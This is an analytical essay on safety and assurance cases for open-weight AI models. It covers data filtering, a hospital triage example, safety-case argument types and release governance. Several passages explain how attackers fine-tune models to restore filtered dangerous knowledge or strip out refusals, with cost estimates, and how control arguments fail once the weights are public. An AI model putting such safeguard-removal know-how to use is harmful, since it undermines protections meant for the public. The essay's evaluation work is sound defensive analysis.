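Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, then trained the models on the missing proteins. Recovering the lost capability took more computing in larger models, but cost at most $79 even for the largest.

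For a model with 300 billion parameters, a hundred times as many, the cost would be about $8,000 if it grows in proportion to size, as it roughly did between the two largest models. If it grows with the square of size, which is closer to what happened between 150 and 650 million parameters, it would be about $800,000. Hardly any organised group would be unable to afford $8,000, but many could not afford $800,000. No published experiment is large enough to show which estimate is closer, and protein models may be a poor guide to language models anyway.

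### The price of removing the safeguard

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full 10,000-step run of the attack in Deep Ignorance takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or $50 at current rental prices. At their price of $4 an hour for an H100, the defender's filtering run would have cost about $11,500, more than 200 times as much as the attack.

The filter is still good value for the developer because it adds so little to the cost of training. Attackers also have expenses besides computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dangerous-biology documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think collecting good hostile data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. As a precaution, they kept their collection of removed documents private.

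This barrier depends on the subject. Most of the viral protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues needed were already public. Good data on the practical details of making a weapon may be very hard to find, though nobody has measured how good the data must be.

However, only one attacker has to restore the missing knowledge, because they can then upload the new weights for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of versions of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. The effort an attack takes is therefore a reasonable measure of how long a safeguard might delay the first dangerous copy, but a poor measure of how many people it would stop afterwards.

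### Why "withstood 10,000 steps" is not a guarantee

A safety certificate for software covers one version. When Microsoft deleted some code from FileX, the assessor withdrew the certificate. A developer who claims tamper resistance is making a promise about every version that an attacker could produce with a given amount of effort, and there are far too many of these to test.

Suppose that *C*(*a*) is the cost of a successful attack *a*. The figure that matters is the cost of the cheapest one:

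*C*\* = the minimum of *C*(*a*) over all attacks that work

An attack that succeeds for $50 proves that *C*\* is at most $50. If an attack fails after $50, a different one might still succeed for $5, so testing can lower the estimate of *C*\* but can never establish a minimum. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and think other forms of tampering would likely work better than theirs.

The arithmetic for failure-free running hours does not apply here because it assumes that failures arrive at random. Attackers choose their methods deliberately and, after a thousand failed attacks, will use the one that works.

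*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the Deep Ignorance models to show that rescaling some of a model's weights can change how further training affects it without changing its answers. After the same short attack, a rescaled copy of the filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on the biology test than the original. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it score 17.3 points lower, although it had lost no knowledge. So part of the resistance a test measures can come from how the weights are scaled, which an attacker can change.

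The number also depends on what counts as success. Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000 tokens to undo filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. The models, filters and subjects differed, and so did the criteria for success. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. Training steps also vary in size. A step in Deep Ignorance covered up to about 33,000 tokens, and a step with a tenth of that text would teach the model much less.

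More precisely, four fine-tuning runs, using one set of documents and two standard methods, failed to restore a 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on a particular biology test within about 10,000 steps. An assessor could use this result to compare filtering with circuit breaking, since both faced the same attack, but not to predict what the next attacker will need.

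## An assurance case for an open-weight model, worked through

A result such as "four fine-tuning runs failed" becomes useful once it supports a claim that somebody needs to make. Suppose a developer has trained a 70-billion-parameter language model, keeps the training data secret and plans to publish the weights under an unrestricted licence. A hospital supplier wants to build the model into a triage aid, which helps emergency nurses decide which patients must see a doctor first. The supplier has to show that its copy is safe enough for that one use, while the developer has to show that publishing the weights will not enable a catastrophe, whoever uses the model and whether or not they alter it.

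### A triage aid built on a fixed copy

In the supplier's design, a nurse measures the patient's pulse, blood pressure and temperature, types a short note and chooses an urgency level from 1 to 5. The model reads the note and proposes its own level. A small conventional program, the rule checker, works out a third level from the measurements alone. The hospital uses the most urgent of the three, so the model can move a patient up the queue but never down. (It can still do harm by moving too many people up, because everyone else then waits longer.)

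The supplier fixes the weights, the software that runs them, the prompt, and the settings that make the output repeatable. It also restricts the output to a single digit, so the model cannot give the nurse bad advice in words. Because the supplier has its own copy of the weights, nobody outside can alter the model it uses. A company that hosts a model can change it overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

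Under the medical software standard IEC 62304, the model is software of unknown provenance, so the supplier needs a defence against its failures. The rule checker provides one, much as Elektrobit's supervisor does for Linux, but it can catch only errors that its rules cover. A patient having a heart attack may have normal measurements and a note that mentions jaw pain. The hospital needs the model because simple rules cannot identify every such patient, so the checker is least effective for the patients the model is supposed to help most.

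### Standards for AI in safety functions

The general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, and some forbid it. BSI, the British standards body, cites this gap as the reason for a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements to use alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026) still describes TS 22440 as a committee draft.

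Until it appears, the supplier can use its forerunner, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI on two scales. The first is how much the AI can affect safety:

- **A1 and A2:** the AI is part of the safety system. At A1 it can make automated decisions, and at A2 it cannot, for instance because it only does diagnostics.
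- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system, with the same distinction.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. This level includes AI that adds protection and whose failure is not critical.
- **D:** separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function at all.

The second scale measures how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, and the technology can be used only at usage level D. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be in Class I.

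If the model alone decided the order of the queue, it would be at A1. In the supplier's design it is arguably at C, because the nurse and the rule checker remain. That classification depends on nurses continuing to judge for themselves. If they come to trust the aid and stop looking for subtle cases, its failures become critical, even if the software hasn't changed. The supplier also has to argue that the model belongs in Class II, which is hard for a model this large. An assessor would probably examine that argument first.

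ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production vehicles, so a hospital supplier could only borrow from it. ISO has already marked it for revision. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements on how to make it safe, so the document instead sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. This is honest, but it gives the assessor a lot of discretion, and two suppliers could write quite different arguments and both conform.

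ISO/PAS 8800 also describes a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis to maintenance. The supplier can follow it for its own test cases and any fine-tuning data, but not for the developer's secret training data. This gap would be smaller with a fully open model such as Apertus or Olmo.

### A kernel with a specification and a model without one

seL4 is a small open-source kernel that can run programs in strictly separated compartments. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 200,000 lines. The specification covers every call in every possible state, so the proof reaches cases that no tester would think of. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. It also could not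 show that the specification described what users need.

The triage model has no specification of this kind. An engineer could prove that the surrounding software accepts only the digits 1 to 5, but to prove that the model rates every urgent patient as urgent, they would first have to define "urgent" for every note a nurse might type. Anyone who could write that definition could turn it into an ordinary program and wouldn't need the model.

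*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, lists specifiability among seven main challenges. As a reasonable first step, it covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. A general language model, which learns mainly from unlabelled text, is further from existing practice.

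TR 5469 describes two practical consequences. Engineers cannot trace a behaviour back to a requirement, because the training data have replaced the individual requirements. They also cannot change one behaviour in isolation. Suppose the supplier finds that the model underrates strokes and fine-tunes it on 500 notes about strokes. The new weights may rate strokes correctly but also rate blood poisoning differently. In Zephyr, an engineer could follow links from a changed file to the tests it affects. Fine-tuning the model puts every earlier test result in doubt, so the supplier must repeat all the tests.

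seL4 could still be useful in the triage aid. If the model and the rule checker ran in separate compartments on a verified configuration, the proof would support the claim that the model cannot corrupt the rule checker. The supplier would still have to rely on testing for the quality of the model's ratings.

### The supplier's case, claim by claim

The top claim might be that, in the named emergency departments, using the aid does not make dangerous delays more common than they are when nurses triage alone.

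| Claim | Evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital runs the copy that the supplier tested | Hashes of the weights and software, and a record of the settings | Complete and cheap |
| The rule checker works, and the model cannot disturb it | Requirements, tests and an analysis of the separation | The supplier can produce it with existing methods |
| The model rarely misses urgent patients whose measurements are normal | A test on patients' notes that a panel of doctors has rated | Possible, but it needs many cases, and doctors disagree |
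| The model had not seen the test cases in training | Notes that nurses wrote after the developer published the weights | Strong, even though the training data are secret |
| The model has no hidden trigger that changes its ratings | Tests with unusual notes | Weak; the design limits the harm to a wrong rating |
| Nurses go on judging for themselves | Simulated shifts, then observation in use | Possible, but the habit may fade |
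| The claim remains true as patients and practice change | Records of missed cases, and regular reassessment | Starts only after launch |
| Somebody answers for the product | The supplier's declaration as manufacturer | Complete |

The third claim needs a number, so suppose the supplier wants 95% confidence that the model misses at most 1% of urgent patients with normal measurements. The arithmetic used earlier for failure-free running gives a sample of about 300 such patients if the model misses none. If it misses three, the sample must be about 775. If one emergency patient in 50 is of this kind, the supplier must collect notes on nearly 39,000 people to find 775. Stroke patients, pregnant women and other groups may each need a separate sample, because a good average can hide poor performance on one group.

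This arithmetic is reasonable here because patients do not choose their symptoms to defeat the model. The supplier still has to test on the kinds of patients the hospitals see. A new epidemic or a change in how nurses abbreviate their notes could make a frozen model perform worse, which is why ISO/PAS 8800 includes field monitoring and periodic re-evaluation of the argument.

A competent supplier could probably complete this case, though perhaps for a narrower use than it had hoped. The developer's secrecy makes the work harder but doesn't prevent it, because the supplier chose the copy of the model, controls the environment it runs in, will hear about failures and can withdraw the product.

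### A user who rejects every assumption

The second case has none of those advantages. Functional safety assumes that the integrator wants the system to be safe, or at least wants to avoid a recall, and so will install a watchdog if the safety manual requires one. Risk assessment under IEC 61508 does cover foreseeable misuse, but the usual example is somebody careless or in a hurry. Somebody who wants to make a weapon benefits from breaking the assumptions, so the instruction "do not disable the refusals" won't stop them and only shows them which safeguard to remove first.

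The developer's claim is mainly about altered versions, which Red Hat's certificate excludes. If anyone makes an altered version that enables a catastrophe, the claim was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that release is irreversible, so the developer cannot fix the problem.

### Four kinds of safety argument

Researchers began adapting safety cases to the most capable AI models in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, and expected developers to move from the first kind towards the last as AI becomes more powerful.

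| Argument | Its claim | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Survives if the tests covered altered versions, but weakens as attackers' methods improve |
| Control | The AI cannot cause one because of monitoring, isolation or other restrictions | Fails, since users run the model without them |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Holds only for copies that nobody has altered |
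| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Is worth as much as their judgement about altered versions |

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), any safety case must contain a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Testing could not establish this figure directly, because it would require 30 million years of observation without such an event. The estimate has to come from expert judgement about each step an attacker must take.

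An inability argument suits open release because Clymer and colleagues designed it for unrestricted systems. A red team works out how someone could use a freely available model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs substitute tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and checks that the model fails them even after fine-tuning. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss supported such an argument.

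The argument also holds only if the model remains incapable for the whole deployment window, the period the safety case covers. To allow for progress, Buhl and colleagues include a buffer in their hypothetical case for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for extra training that uses about a tenth of the original compute. Once progress exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. For gpt-oss, a tenth of the compute would cost around $420,000 at the price assumed earlier, less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI gave its imagined attacker. Their example is a hosted model, so the developer can still close the service if the new case fails. If the weights had been published, the developer would learn from the failed renewal that the world had become more dangerous but would have no way to respond.

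*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, so developers will have to rely on trustworthiness. This affects open-weight developers most. When a hosted model becomes too capable for an inability argument, its developer can turn to control and then to trustworthiness. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable fallback, because an attacker can remove the restrictions and retrain the model's behaviour. Tamper resistance would help, but no published method has been shown to last.

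Two other arguments still hold after the weights are published. The first is that the release adds little to the risk from existing models, as judged at the date of release. The second is that society can withstand the misuse, for instance because companies that make DNA refuse dangerous orders, or because defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. The second argument does not require control over the weights, but it depends on people the developer does not employ.

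### What monitoring contributes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hosted model capable enough to be dangerous. The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, screens every request and answer, bans suspicious accounts, pays people to report ways around the safeguards, and updates the defences every 24 hours.

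They measure the added risk as the difference between the expected damage with the model and without it. In each situation, the expected damage is

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are prepared to spend. Safeguards help by using up attackers' time. If a plan needs *r* requests and an attacker could otherwise make *Q* a day, the plan takes

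*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days

where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards. Take a plan that needs 600 requests, at ten a day. Without safeguards it takes 60 days. If each request costs an extra half a day of evasion, it takes 360 days, and many people will give up. If the developer publishes the weights, one skilled person can strip out the refusals and upload the result. For everyone else, *E*(*r*) falls to the time it takes to download a file, and the plan takes 60 days again.

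The example also includes a simulation in which somebody finds a way past all the safeguards at once. Risk then takes about three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it can act in time, by restricting access if necessary. If the weights had been published, the developer would be unable to respond, and risk would cross the limit after those three months.

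The same case includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because outsiders seem unlikely to be both willing and able to remove them. That is plausible for software on the company's own servers but plainly false for open weights.

### The developer's case, claim by claim

What remains is an inability argument, with some support from comparison and from society's defences. For a model that is not very dangerous to begin with, the case might look like this:

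| Claim | Evidence that exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious route to catastrophe | Expert studies of biology, hacking and a few other dangers | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
| The danger threshold is low enough, and the developer set it before testing | Companies' own safety policies | Published criteria that outsiders can check |
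| No affordable modification takes the model past the threshold | Worst-case tests, which few developers report | Proof that a better attack does not exist |
| This remains true as attackers' methods improve | Forecasts and a safety margin | An end date, since the weights do not expire |
| The release adds little to what attackers already have | Comparisons with other published models | Equal tests of those models, and a limit on the accumulated risk |
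| If one of these claims fails, somebody can reduce the danger | Defences such as repaired software | Any action by the developer on existing copies |
| Somebody accepts the remaining risk | The developer's decision to publish | A duty to the people who would bear the harm |

A weak model can pass easily. If it cannot follow a laboratory protocol even after expensive retraining, it is far enough below the threshold to allow for uncertainty about future methods. The case becomes fragile as the model approaches the threshold, because the third and fourth claims then depend on whether the red team was slightly better or worse than the next attacker.

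Safety engineers have criticised this style of argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases tend to justify deployment by reporting that tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft, they argue, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into an engine are one step among many. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the system goes out of service.

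The criticism from Feakins and colleagues is fair, but an open-weight developer can address only half of it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is the kind of design decision they want covered, and the developer can record why it chose the filter and what the filter missed. It cannot address the other half, because published weights never go out of service. Feakins and colleagues organise their own example around controls during development, deployment and post-deployment, and an open-weight developer would have to leave most of the post-deployment part blank.

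They also describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever owns the risk may stop reducing it only when further measures would require sacrifices grossly out of proportion to their benefit. This is a stricter test for the developer than comparison with other models. The developer would have to explain why hosting the model, or sharing it only with vetted researchers, would sacrifice more benefit than the lower risk could justify.

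### Who should sign

The supplier signs the first case, and nobody seriously disputes that. The second case has several candidates.

**The releasing developer** knows the most about the model and makes the only decision that can prevent the harm. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also calls for developers to accept more responsibility before release, because licence terms offer little protection afterwards. It cites reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The developer can sign a statement limited to what it tested, what margin it left and why it judged the release acceptable. This answers the objection that it would be signing for the acts of strangers, because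 it does not have to promise that nobody will misuse the model.

That narrower signature is worth little if each company chooses its own threshold. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with minimal checks.

**Each deployer** could sign for its own use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* assigns product liability to companies that deploy modified models, in line with the new European directive. This gives the hospital supplier a good reason to be careful. But an attacker will not sign, and the paper accepts that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

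**A steward**, such as a foundation, could keep a register of versions and their hashes, collect reports of failures, and publish tests that every deployer can reuse. This would make the supplier's case much less work to build, as ELISA hopes to do for Linux. A steward could maintain the evidence for the second case but could not honestly guarantee the claim, because it has no more control over downloaded copies than the developer.

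For some models, nobody should sign the assurance case, because nobody should release them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of AI that can create weapons of mass destruction, and gives expert-level ability in virology as an example. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too capable for any safe level of openness. This seems right for a model that has crossed such a threshold, because the inability argument has failed and no other argument about the model can replace it. If a model is below the threshold, somebody still has to certify that it is. Probably the best arrangement is for the developer to sign the case and an outside reviewer with access to hostile versions of the model to review it, with neither able to move the threshold after seeing the results.

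### Does withholding weights miss the main risks?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on open weights may move risk to places where it is harder to detect. Most countries cannot train advanced models, and only 39 host public cloud regions. If governments and companies in countries that cannot train these models also cannot download weights, they must depend on foreign services or unofficial channels. The paper cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls. It also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

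Its other main point is that a rule about publishing weights does nothing about customers who fine-tune closed models. The paper favors controlling the computers instead, using chips that can report what training they have done and limit large unverified jobs.

The argument about dependence is strong against a general ban on open weights but much weaker against a threshold that affects only the most dangerous models, because a ministry or hospital could still download everything below it. The evidence for displacement is also indirect. Chip smugglers were evading limits on hardware, and the employees in the survey were mostly breaking their employers' rules. Neither case shows what people do when a laboratory withholds one set of weights.

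The point about fine-tuning is correct, but a company can still monitor or close its own service. Controls on chips might eventually give governments similar powers over open models. They would have to cover most of the powerful chips in use, including those already sold, and weights published before then would remain available on older machines. Chip controls may be worth building, but a developer cannot cite them today as evidence for a release.

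### Staged release, expiry dates and insurance

Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The developer might first host the model, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. Özcan and colleagues compare the middle stage to medical archives such as the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with approved users. While the model is hosted, the developer can use a control argument and watch how people try to misuse it. Vetted researchers can then try modifications that a hosted service does not allow, which gives better evidence for the third claim in the developer's case.

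The middle stage is only as secure as its least careful recipient. If 20 institutions have the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. With 200 institutions, it is about 87%. A developer should therefore keep the group small and withhold any model whose publication it would regard as a disaster.

Expiry dates work well for the triage aid. The supplier's approval could lapse after two years unless new records and tests support it. If the renewal fails, the supplier withdraws the product. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that regulators reassess a system before extending its deployment window. A licence for the weights could also expire, but only law-abiding users would stop using them. An end date on the developer's safety claim would still serve as a warning. If the developer expects its margin to last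 18 months, companies that screen DNA orders or repair software know how long they have to prepare.

The difference between the two cases is even clearer in insurance. An insurer could probably cover the triage aid, because individual claims would be limited in size, many hospitals would share the cost, and records of missed patients would show whether the premium was right. Suppose that a catastrophe involving the developer's model would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $1,000 a year if the yearly probability is one in ten million, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, but $10 million a year if it is one in a thousand. An insurer has no history of such events to help it judge which probability is right, and one event could bankrupt it. Victims might also be unable to prove which model the attacker had used.

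Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident and require it to carry insurance up to a fixed amount. A comparable rule for dangerous weights would at least give an insurer a reason to demand the test results before publication. But if the insurance covered $500 million of a $10 billion loss, the public would bear the other 95% unless the developer could pay it.
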